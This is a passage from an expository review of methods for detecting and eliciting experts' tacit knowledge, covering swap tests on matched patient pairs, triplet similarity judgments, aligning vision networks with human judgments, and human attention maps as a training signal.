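The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Under H₀, someone who already knows X learns nothing more about the outcome from hearing the expert's prediction. The test has four steps:

1. Choose L pairs of cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Then count the errors again.
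4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000, and calculate how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones (with ties broken at random).

If an expert uses only the recorded features, chance determines which of two cases with identical recorded features gets which prediction, so swapping the two predictions should help as often as it hurts. If swapping nearly always makes the predictions worse across many such pairs, the expert could tell the cases apart by something that was not recorded.

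Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A physician had to decide whether to admit each patient. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help with this decision. It combines nine characteristics, such as pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

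| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was arguably better than the physicians' judgment. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 caught almost as many of the patients who needed care as the physicians did, and sent home more of those who didn't.

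Yet the physicians knew something that the score's inputs did not capture. Among 500 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 21 pairs and removed errors in 2. In the other 477, the two patients had the same outcome or had received the same decision, so a swap would not have changed the number of errors. If the physicians had been unable to tell the patients apart, a swap would have been equally likely to add or remove errors in each of the 23 pairs where it mattered, and the chance of it adding errors in 21 or more would have been about 1 in 30,000. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in 2.

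To explain how an expert can add information and still be less accurate than an algorithm, Alur and colleagues imagine an outcome that depends on two quantities. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is above or below average. The algorithm has the exact value of one and no information about the other. Its predictions can easily be more accurate than the expert's, even though the expert has some information about both quantities.

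One weakness of the study is that admission itself might affect the outcome, for example by making an urgent procedure more likely. That would make the physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

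The test also depends on good matches. If two patients differ slightly in their recorded features, the physician may have been responding to that difference. Alur and colleagues prove that when H₀ is true, the chance of wrongly rejecting it at a chosen level α is at most

α + (1 − (1 − ε*)^L) + 1/(K + 1)

where K is the number of shuffles. The quantity ε* comes from the worst-matched pair. It measures how far the chance that the two predictions fell the way they did, and not the other way round, is from one half. It is 0 for identical cases. But if it were only 0.001, the middle term would already be 0.39 with 500 pairs, and the guarantee would be nearly worthless. Nine characteristics were few enough to yield 1,000 exact pairs. No two X-rays are identical, so the test in this form can't be used on images.

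### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with cases that a whole class of algorithms fails to tell apart. Let F be the class of algorithms. A group of cases S is indistinguishable to F if, for every algorithm f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Within the group, no algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the outcome by more than a small amount α. If the expert's predictions do, the expert is using something that none of the algorithms has captured.

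One test of this used 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. All eight algorithms predicted atelectasis for 148 of the patients (29.6%). The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist answered "no" for 18 of the 42 (43%) but only 17 of the 106 (16%), and so could partly separate patients whom the algorithms had all classified the same way. The other two radiologists could as well.

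This result comes closer to detecting an unnamed feature than the emergency-department result, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray. Whatever they used was in the image, and eight algorithms trained on more than 200,000 images had missed it or had not used it well enough. But the correct answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any habit that radiologists share, including a shared mistake, would count as accuracy. The three radiologists were also not much more accurate in this group than someone who answered "yes" for every patient. That person would get 106 patients right, while the radiologists got 107, 97 and 107.

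In a second experiment, people looked at a photograph of a group that had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether the group had succeeded. The algorithms received 33 features that researchers had extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their distribution of ages. The best algorithm was right 72.2% of the time on new photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. But people's guesses still predicted success within every group of photographs that the algorithm scored alike. People therefore either saw something outside the 33 features or combined the 33 in a way that the algorithms could not. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the algorithms were decision trees at most five questions deep.

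The same group returned to the emergency-department data in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups that matched on all nine characteristics, but most groups were too small to analyse separately. When they instead grouped patients by Glasgow-Blatchford score, the physicians' decisions still predicted the outcome at most values of the score. The physicians' decisions also added information to any decision tree up to three questions deep.

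Both 2024 papers acknowledge that an expert who beats every algorithm in F may have information outside X, may be using a rule outside F, or both. They suggest that if F contains every rule a person could plausibly apply, the expert must have information outside X. This argument works best for slow, deliberate reasoning, which is probably no more complicated than a modest decision tree. It is much weaker for perception, because a radiologist's half-second impression of a scan may involve more computation than anyone could write out as a rule.

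### Unnamed or merely unrecorded?

The meaning of a positive result on the 2023 test depends on what the researchers include in X. For a chick sexer who sorts photographs, X might be a list of measurements, such as the size and colour of the bump. If the list omits the bump's convexity, the test can detect that the sexer is using something else. If X is every pixel of the photograph, it already includes the convexity. A sexer who has only the photographs then cannot add anything, because two photographs that match on every pixel look the same to the sexer too. Researchers can therefore detect an unnamed feature in an image only by comparing the expert with a list of named features or a limited class of algorithms. A positive result then does not show whether the expert saw more in the image or had some other source of information.

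In the emergency department, other sources seem likely. Alur and colleagues point out that blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, that the score doesn't include them, and that a physician can ask whether the patient takes any. Blood thinner use is a named feature that is missing from the data. In the child-protection experiment described in *Better Together?* (2025), the agency had deliberately withheld information about current concerns from the algorithm and left it to the caseworkers. A test would presumably detect that the caseworkers had more information, and the reason would be known without eliciting anything from them.

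*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) used written notes to investigate what the extra information was. It adapted the test to academic advisors at Georgia State University, who had logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. The advisors were trying to change the outcome as well as predict it, which complicates the test. Good help might go mainly to students in trouble, who then still get lower grades than average, so the paper looked for links with both good and bad outcomes. It also proved that no amount of data on students' records, advisors' actions and outcomes can establish that the advisors were choosing well, because exactly the same data could arise if they were not.

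Five of the 20 kinds of help, making up about two-thirds of all the help given, were linked to grades or continued enrolment in ways that the students' records did not explain. This evidence is weaker than the hospital evidence because all five results were only just statistically significant. Some of these links may also exist because students who intend to stay enrolled are more likely to ask for advice about next term's schedule. But the advisors' notes did mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, so the advisors could put this information into words. For example, one student could not walk far because of a medical condition, and the advisor found classes in nearby buildings.

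Other researchers try to estimate the value of such information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) estimates how much an ideal decision maker would gain from knowing people's decisions in addition to the recorded signals. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also treats people's decisions as a stand-in for private information that a model may lack. *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes language models to discover complementary signals.

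All these methods need a record of what happened, so they don't work where the expert's opinion is the only standard. They also miss features that influence experts without predicting the outcome. Alur and colleagues mention a finding that judges gave young offenders longer sentences after unexpected defeats of a local university's football team, and something in defendants' mug shots may sway judges too. In the lens model, such influences only lower R_s, and in the swap test they look like noise. But a system trained on the judges' decisions could learn them if its data contained traces of them.

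A test that finds something doesn't describe what it found. Schechtman and colleagues could consult the advisors' notes, but notes from the chick sexers would have helped little.

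## What can be learned from judgments of similarity?

An expert who cannot describe a feature can still make comparisons. A chick sexer may be sure that two photographs belong together and a third does not, without being able to say what the two have in common. Researchers call this a triplet judgment. The person either picks the odd one out of three items or chooses which of two items is more like a third, so they don't have to put the similarity into words.

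### How comparisons place items on a line

Suppose that a sexer compares four photographs, A, B, C and D, only by how far the bump bulges, and cannot say so. The photographs then have positions on a line from flat to round, although nobody has measured them. Four items can stand in 24 orders, or 12 if an order and its mirror image count as one. Four answers are enough to find the right one:

| Question | Answer | What it implies | Orders still possible |
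|---|---|---|---|
| Which of A, B and C is the odd one out? | C | A–B is shorter than A–C and B–C | 8 |
| Which of B, C and D is the odd one out? | B | C–D is shorter than B–C and B–D | 4 |
| Is A or B more like C? | B | B–C is shorter than A–C | 2 |
| Is C or D more like B? | C | B–C is shorter than B–D | 1 |

If C lay between A and B, it would be closer to each of them than they are to each other, so the answer "C" rules out the four orders that put C there. The answer "B" rules out three more orders in the same way. It also rules out a fourth, whose distances would contradict the earlier answer. In the end only the order A, B, C, D remains. The photographs also fall into two groups, A with B and C with D, because A–B and C–D are both shorter than B–C, although nobody asked the sexer to sort them.

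The answers don't show which end of the line is male, or whether the line has anything to do with the bump. Somebody has to find that out by looking along the row of photographs to see what changes. A learned system can use the positions even if nobody has worked out what they stand for.

### From odd-one-out choices to 66 dimensions

People usually compare things in more than one respect, and they don't always give the same answer twice. A model of real choices therefore needs several numbers for each item, and probabilities in place of fixed answers. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced such a model, and Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, used it to look for the "core dimensions" by which people make sense of objects. When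 a person sees objects i, j and k, the probability that they keep i and j together and reject k is

P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for object i. The dot product xᵢ·xⱼ comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so it is large when both objects have high values in the same entries.

For example, each list might have two entries, one for how animal-like an object is and one for how red it is. A fox might be (2, 1), a cat (2, 0) and a tomato (0, 2). The dot products are 4 for the fox and the cat, 2 for the fox and the tomato, and 0 for the cat and the tomato. The model then predicts that about 87% of people will keep the fox with the cat, 12% will keep it with the tomato, and fewer than 2% will keep the cat with the tomato.

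Nobody knows the entries in advance, so a computer starts with random lists and adjusts them to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. It must keep every number at zero or above, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero, which makes the lists sparse. If the numbers were unrestricted, one could rotate all the lists together without changing any dot product, so a single entry would have no particular meaning. The restrictions usually make each entry reflect one property, which researchers can often guess by looking at the objects with the highest values for that entry.

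The objects came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects. Covering every possible triplet would take about 1.06 billion judgments. The 2020 study used 1.46 million and found 49 dimensions. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people and found 66 dimensions. That total is still less than half a percent of the possible triplets. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples of such dimensions.

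The 66-dimension model correctly predicted 64.1% of choices not used to train it, where guessing would score 33%. The noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people disagree, was about 68%. The 49-dimension model, built from fewer judgments, had reached 64.6%, so the larger collection did not improve this score. The larger collection did make the dimensions finer, separating green things from plants and replacing a dimension for food with one for desserts. It also improved predictions of how people rated the similarity of items within one category.

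People agreed with themselves much more than with each other. When participants saw the same triplet again 16 to 20 triplets later, they repeated their choice 86% of the time. This is an upper limit, because some of them probably remembered their earlier answer. Even so, Hebart and colleagues think models of individual people could explain a good deal more of their choices. That matters for expertise, because a feature that only a few specialists use would disappear in an average over 12,340 members of the public.

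The THINGS experiments show that researchers can recover features from people who were never asked to describe any. They are weaker evidence that the method finds unnamed features, since Hebart and colleagues describe all 66 dimensions as interpretable. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, pointed out that the objects were all concrete, though he thought the method might extend to abstract concepts. The look of materials is a more demanding subject because people have fewer words for it. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) collected over 1.8 million triplet judgments of 600 photographs showing 200 kinds of material. It found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", and describes these too as intuitively interpretable.

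### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

There are n!/2 possible orders of n items on a line, counting mirror images as one. A question with two possible answers can at best halve the number of orders that remain, so finding the right order takes at least log₂(n!/2) answers, which grows roughly as n·log₂ n. If the items differ in d independent ways, the minimum is roughly d times as large. Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak proved in 2011 that it is at least on the order of d·n·log n comparisons, and that comparisons chosen at random cannot achieve it.

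For 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions, d·n·log₂ n is about 1.3 million. This estimate is rough because the formula omits a constant factor and the theory assumes that people never contradict themselves, but it explains why a few million judgments can replace a billion.

Asking questions at random is wasteful because earlier answers often imply later ones. After three answers about the chick photographs, the possible orders are A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C. Asking whether C or D is more like B would show which order is right, but asking whether A or B is more like D would not, since the answer is B in both. In 2011, Omer Tamuz and colleagues used this idea in a method called the crowd kernel. It estimates the positions of the items from the answers so far, then looks for the question whose answer is likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

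Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, applied the same principle to 50,000 photographs. Each participant saw one photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it, in order. Such a trial is worth 13 simple comparisons, because the first choice beats seven alternatives and the second beats six. There are more than 10³⁶ possible trials, most of which would show nine unrelated things, such as a fire engine, a banana and a squid. Roads and Love expected people to answer these more or less at random. After each round of answers, they therefore estimated every photograph's position along with the uncertainty about it, and chose new trials by their expected information gain:

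gain = H(Z | D) − H(Z | D, new answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Z stands for the positions and D for the answers so far. The difference is an average over the answers the person might give. Roads and Love collected 384,277 trials from 5,572 people, equivalent to about 5 million simple comparisons, and more answers would still have improved the positions.

James Zou, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Adam Kalai (2015) used adaptive questions to find features that people had not yet mentioned. Their method shows a person three examples and asks for a feature that two of them share and the third lacks. Other people then mark which of the remaining examples have that feature, and the marks guide the choice of the next three. If the three examples are alike in every feature found so far, the person has to find a new one. Zou and colleagues proved that, under two simple assumptions about how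 features are arranged, the method finds all of them with less work than any fixed list of questions. However, the person has to put each feature into words so that others can mark it, so the method finds only features that people can name once they see the right contrast.

### Changing a network to match people's judgments

Positions based on triplets cover only the items that people compared. The THINGS judgments used one picture of each object, so if the apple in the picture was red, the judgments provide no position for a green one. To handle new pictures, researchers need a neural network that computes a representation from any image. They can then adjust that representation until it agrees with people's judgments.

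Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, did this in a simple way. They took six sets of 120 photographs, such as animals, fruits and furniture, and had people rate the similarity of every pair within a set from 0 to 10. Over 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings. The researchers then took a network that had learned to classify photographs, and gave each of its features a weight:

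sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here sᵢⱼ is the predicted similarity of images i and j, fᵢₖ is the value of the network's k-th feature for image i, and wₖ is that feature's weight. The method changes only the weights, so it can emphasise or suppress features the network already has but cannot add any. The best network had 4,096 features.

Reweighting raised the average share of the variation in people's ratings that the network's predictions accounted for from 0.37 to 0.68. The predictions had largely failed to reflect how people group animals into families, but after reweighting they reproduced most of this structure. Part of the gain depended on fitting the weights to other pairs that contained the same photographs, and the average was 0.49 for photographs not used in the fitting. For new photographs of furniture, the share was 0.35, slightly worse than the 0.37 without reweighting. Weights learned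 from fruits also failed on animals, so they captured what matters when people compare fruits rather than a general notion of similarity.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, made a larger attempt in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which Nature published in November 2025. They argue that vision networks represent similarities between closely related things well, such as two breeds of dog, but do badly on broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most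 vision networks choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

The THINGS judgments cover too few pictures to retrain a large network directly. It would memorise them and lose many of its other abilities. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze a strong vision network and trained only a small transformation of its representation, x′ = Wx + b, to match the THINGS judgments. The targets included how divided people were over each triplet, and a penalty kept W from disturbing the original similarities too much. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
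2. The teacher then judged triplets from about a million other photographs. The researchers grouped the photographs into clusters by the teacher's representation and drew two from one cluster and the third from another.
3. They trained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher for each triplet, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people and compared the networks with the majority choice:

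| Type of triplet | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement of one person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A network can score higher than individual people because the majority's choice is steadier than one person's. The aligned networks were also more uncertain about the triplets that people took longer to decide on. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 afterwards.

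The students improved at other tasks too. When they learned each category from one labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of photographs that people recognise but networks tend to get wrong. Judgments of similarity can therefore give a network useful information that ordinary labels did not.

The largest gains by far came on broad distinctions that everyone has words for, such as animals versus food. Among triplets from a single category, where an expert's unnamed feature would presumably matter, the weaker networks improved but the best score did not change. The million extra photographs added no new human judgments. The teacher only extrapolated from people's choices about 1,854 pictures, so it could not pass on a feature that those choices did not reflect.

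### Asking which of a robot's movements are alike

The same kind of question can help establish what should matter in a robot's behaviour. Developers often train a robot with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and they can estimate the formula by asking people which of two behaviours is better, as they also do with texts. These answers have the same weakness as labels. Suppose a robot carries coffee past a laptop, and in every movement people approve of, the cup stays away from the laptop and the arm stays low. The robot could learn to keep its arm low, even if people care only about the cup's position.

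SIRL, a method that Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns the features before the reward function. A person sees three movements and picks the two that are most alike. If the person groups a high movement with a low one because both keep the coffee away from the laptop, the height of the arm is probably irrelevant. If the person separates two movements that look almost the same, some small difference must matter. A network learns to give similar representations to movements that the person groups together, and the developer then estimates the reward function from these representations. One set of answers can serve several tasks because the answers concern which features matter rather than which outcome is better.

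In simulations and a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that these representations worked better in new situations than ones learned without similarity questions, though they describe the representations as far from perfect. A person can also demonstrate a single feature by moving the robot's arm, but they must have that feature in mind. They can answer a similarity question without having the feature in mind, although they must compare the movements in the respect that matters for the task.

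### Which features comparisons miss

How similar two things seem depends on context. Roads and Love note that a beer bottle resembles cigarettes because both are age-restricted, and resembles a soft drink because both are beverages. In a triplet, the third item provides the context. THINGS averages over many third items, which gives a general measure of similarity but mixes the contexts together. Muttenthaler and colleagues list as a limitation that their networks give two images the same similarity whatever appears beside them.

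A radiologist might group three scans by the patient's build or the quality of the image, neither of which determines the diagnosis. The researcher can instead ask the radiologist to compare the scans by how worrying they are. This instruction has to name the judgment, but not the features the radiologist uses to make it.

Some comparisons have no stable answer. For *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed 115 people two pairs of words or pictures at a time and asked which pair was more alike. They had paired the words at random. Twelve systems that compute representations of words or images matched people's choices between 52% and 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the systems are only partly aligned with human judgment. But when exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed only 52.8% of the time. The researchers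 attribute this partly to the even balance of answers, which they say raises the agreement expected by chance. With two options, however, balanced answers make chance agreement as low as possible. People probably had no shared basis for choosing, so there was little for a system to match.

Rare features are a more serious problem for eliciting expertise. In the model that Hebart and colleagues fitted, a feature adds to the similarity of two items only if both have it. If all three items in a triplet have it to the same degree, it raises all three similarities equally and doesn't affect which pair is most similar. A triplet is therefore informative about a feature only if exactly two of its items have it. If one item in 100 has the feature, about 3 random triplets in 10,000 are informative, or some 1,400 out of 4.7 million. If one item in 1,000 has it, only about 14 of the 4.7 million are.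 The chick sexers' rare types could easily be missing from such a collection.

Even in an informative triplet, a more noticeable feature may decide the choice. Suppose that scans 1 and 2 share a subtle sign of disease, which adds 0.5 to their dot product, while scans 2 and 3 come from patients of similar build, which adds 3. The model predicts that people will keep scans 1 and 2 together 7.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% without the sign. Detecting this difference reliably would take over a thousand judgments with the sign and as many without it. A model that lacked the sign would predict the choices almost as well, so a high score does not show that a model has captured everything that matters. The THINGS results fit this pattern, since the model gained 17 dimensions without becoming more accurate.

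Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing items that match on everything noticeable, much as Alur and colleagues matched emergency patients. If three scans match in the patient's build, age and every listed finding, a radiologist who still sees an odd one out must be using something else. Researchers can also use known diagnoses to include far more cases of a rare disease than would occur by chance. Collecting these judgments takes an expert's time, whereas most of the judgments described here came from members of the public recruited online.

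### How well can words replace the comparisons?

If people can describe everything that makes two items similar, researchers could collect a description of each item and let a computer compare the texts, instead of asking people to compare the items. This would also require far fewer responses, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words Are All You Need?*, calculate that rating every pair of 1,000 video clips five times would take about 2.5 million judgments. Collecting ten descriptions of each clip would take 10,000 responses.

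Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, tried this on the photographs that Peterson and colleagues had used. They took a short label for each photograph, such as "red onion", and about 15 free descriptions, and turned both into lists of numbers with language models. They then reweighted the numbers in the way that Peterson and colleagues had reweighted the vision network's features. The figures below are the share of variance in people's ratings that each method explained for photographs it had not been fitted to:

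| Photographs | Vision network | Labels and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Fruits | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Vegetables | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Furniture | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Various objects | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.66 |

*Words Are All You Need?* extended the comparison to emotional speech and video clips of human activities, and to 611 networks that used no text. For the videos, similarities from the best network had a correlation of 0.65 with people's judgments, while similarities from short tags that people had written had a correlation of 0.74. Methods that combined text with a sensory network did best for images, sound and video, and agreed with people's judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other. The text and the networks therefore each contained something that the other lacked, although the gains from combining them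 were modest.

The method of collecting the tags made a large difference. Each participant saw the tags that earlier participants had given, rated them, and added any that seemed missing. Tags from the first round correlated only 0.44 with people's judgments of the videos, while those from the last round reached 0.74. A single highly rated tag per video gave 0.35. People could therefore name much more of what made the videos similar than they mentioned at first. This suggests that some features seem unnamed only because nobody has asked enough people, or asked them more than once.

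Features that people cannot name explain at most part of the remaining gap. Some of it exists because people disagree, and some because language models compare texts imperfectly. People were also instructed to leave unimportant details out of their descriptions, so they did not mention some features they had words for.

The gap could also be too small, since a language model can supply a resemblance that the describer left out. It places "tiger" and "leopard" close together because it has learned from other texts that both are big cats. The describer never mentioned the shape of the head or the way the animal moves, and may be unable to describe either. This only works for things that have names and that people have written about at length. If novices described 18 photographs of chicks' vents, they would probably write much the same thing each time, and a computer comparing their descriptions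 could not tell the males from the females.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest studying how expertise changes the gap between people's similarity judgments and what their descriptions predict. For example, trained musicians can describe a chord in detail, while novices may hear how two chords differ but have no words for it. Novices' descriptions should therefore predict their own similarity judgments less well. The same comparison could be made with radiologists or chick sexers, using triplets of items that match on every feature these experts can name.

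## Can people show a feature by looking, marking or giving examples?

Similarity judgments require a great many answers and can easily miss a feature that is rare or subtle. An expert can also show a feature more directly, by looking at it, marking where it is in a picture, or picking out examples that have it.

### Attention that people could not report

Armengol-Urpi, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement*, tested whether people's attention can show what they have learned when their words do not. According to MIT News' *How some skills become second nature*, 30 volunteers each sorted more than 120 pictures into two groups. Every picture had a coloured, patterned shape on each side. The shape, colour and pattern on one side determined the right answer, and those on the other side were random. Nobody told the volunteers this. They more or less guessed for the first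 half of the experiment and then became accurate.

Cameras tracked the volunteers' eyes throughout. Because people can attend to something without looking straight at it, the researchers also recorded brain waves with sensors worn on the head (EEG). The two shapes flickered at different rates, too fast for anyone to notice, and a volunteer's brain waves synchronised with the flicker of whichever shape they were attending to.

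Both measures showed that the volunteers attended to the whole picture at first and mainly to the informative side by the end. In a survey, however, they said they had focused on the entire picture. The researchers then showed volunteers maps of their own attention, and the volunteers' accuracy improved further. According to MIT News, every participant saw these maps, but the paper's abstract compares the people who received the feedback with "an equally trained control group", which improved less. The control group is important because extra practice alone could have raised accuracy.

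The volunteers are more like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers than like chick sexers. They had the words "left" and "right" but hadn't noticed that one side mattered to them. The maps could show them which side to look at, but not which combination of shape, colour and pattern to look for. The volunteers may have been more aware than the survey suggests, since Ericsson and Simon would expect people to answer poorly when asked afterwards how they did a task, even if they had briefly noticed the side while doing it.

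### Training a system on people's maps

An attention map can also show where people looked or what they marked. In his 2023 thesis, *Capturing Tacit Knowledge of Experts through the Study of Visual Attention*, Armengol Urpí gave an image classifier such maps along with the pictures and labels. The maps significantly improved the classifier's performance when few training pictures were available.

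It makes sense that maps help most when pictures are scarce. Suppose each picture has 100 regions, each either bright or dark, and one region determines the label. With five labelled pictures, each of the other 99 regions has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five labels by luck, so about three of them will. If a map narrows the search to ten regions, the expected number of lucky matches falls to about 0.3. With 20 labelled pictures, there would almost certainly be no lucky matches even without a map.

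A map can also help against shortcuts that more pictures do not eliminate, such as the grass under the cows. Developers do this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_label + λ · d(M_system, M_human)

Here L_label measures how badly the system's answers match the labels, M_human is the human map, and M_system is a map of which parts of the picture influenced the system's answer. d is the distance between the two maps, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. A common choice for M_system is a saliency map, which shows how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly.

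Suppose a map has only two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. A person who marks only the animal produces the map (1, 0). A cow detector's map might be (0.9, 0.1) and a grass detector's (0.1, 0.9). The squared distances from the human map are then 0.02 and 1.62. Both detectors get every label right, so L_label is about the same for both, but the penalty is smaller for the cow detector.

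A map can separate the two rules even if every cow in the collection is on grass, because it works on photographs where the rules give the same answer. DivDis and ACE need some photographs on which the rules give different answers.

The main weakness of comparing a system's saliency map with a human's is that the system's map can be noisy. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) reports that saliency maps are often noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features as they process an input. A difference between the two maps may therefore partly reflect noise rather than the system's reliance on the wrong features.

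### Why more accurate networks looked less human

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known use of this kind of penalty. The work began with a comparison that used human maps from two games. In ClickMe, a player marks the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object, and a neural network tries to name the object from those parts alone. In Clicktionary, another person tries to name it instead. ClickMe covered 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and Clicktionary covered 200 others.

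The researchers compared the players' maps with saliency maps from 84 networks. They calculated each network's alignment score by dividing its correlation with the players' maps by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the players. A network that matched the players as closely as the two halves matched each other would score 100%. DenseNet121 had the highest alignment on ClickMe, at only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, ConvNext, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly and had an alignment of 22%, the same as a network that classified 63% correctly.

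People tended to mark parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks used more of the surroundings. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than a single average of the players' maps, which is the same for every photograph.

Fel and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they consider about equally likely. The newer networks may have found valid features that people don't use, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, which has errors in its labels.

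Their correction, the neural harmonizer, adds the following loss to training:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖₂ + L_label + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

In the first term, g is the network's map and φ is the players' map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the term compares the maps' broad areas as well as their details. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because clicks and saliency values come in different units. The ⁺ replaces negative values with 0, which limits the comparison to areas of above-average importance. The last term discourages large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θⱼ. Photographs that no player had marked contributed to every term except the first.

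Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. In one of them, a vision transformer, alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. The higher alignment is mostly evidence that the penalty works as designed, since the test maps came from the same game as the training maps.

In a second, more independent experiment, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph showed an animal. They could see between 1% and 100% of the parts that Clicktionary players had marked as important. The harmonised transformer's accuracy rose with the visible share much as people's did, although its training had not required this. The ordinary transformer needed more of the picture.

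However, players click on what they believe is important, so their maps can contain the same plausible mistakes as interview answers. The MIT volunteers would presumably have marked both sides of the picture. Tracking gaze avoids this problem, but people also look at things that turn out not to matter.

### What later comparisons found

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre found the same pattern in a larger set of networks. Linsley and Serre had also worked on the 2022 study. The most human-like network had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture designed to fool a network. It captured about half of the variation in people's maps, and alignment with those maps dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Harmonised networks responded to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way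 than ordinary ones and better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. Linsley and colleagues conclude that training on more internet data alone won't bring further improvements of this kind.

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two systems that process both pictures and text to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find a particular object or to remember the scene. Neither system had been trained on recordings of people's gaze. When one of them, Qwen3-VL, was told to search, the places it chose correlated at 0.73 with where people looked while searching, but only at 0.15 with where they looked while viewing the scene freely. In scenes without the object, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19. The system could not have been pointing at the object in those scenes, so it must have used some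 knowledge of where such objects usually are.

A system can predict where people would look without relying on those places when it answers a question. In Zhang's experiment, the points the systems gave as answers matched human gaze better than maps taken from inside the systems did.

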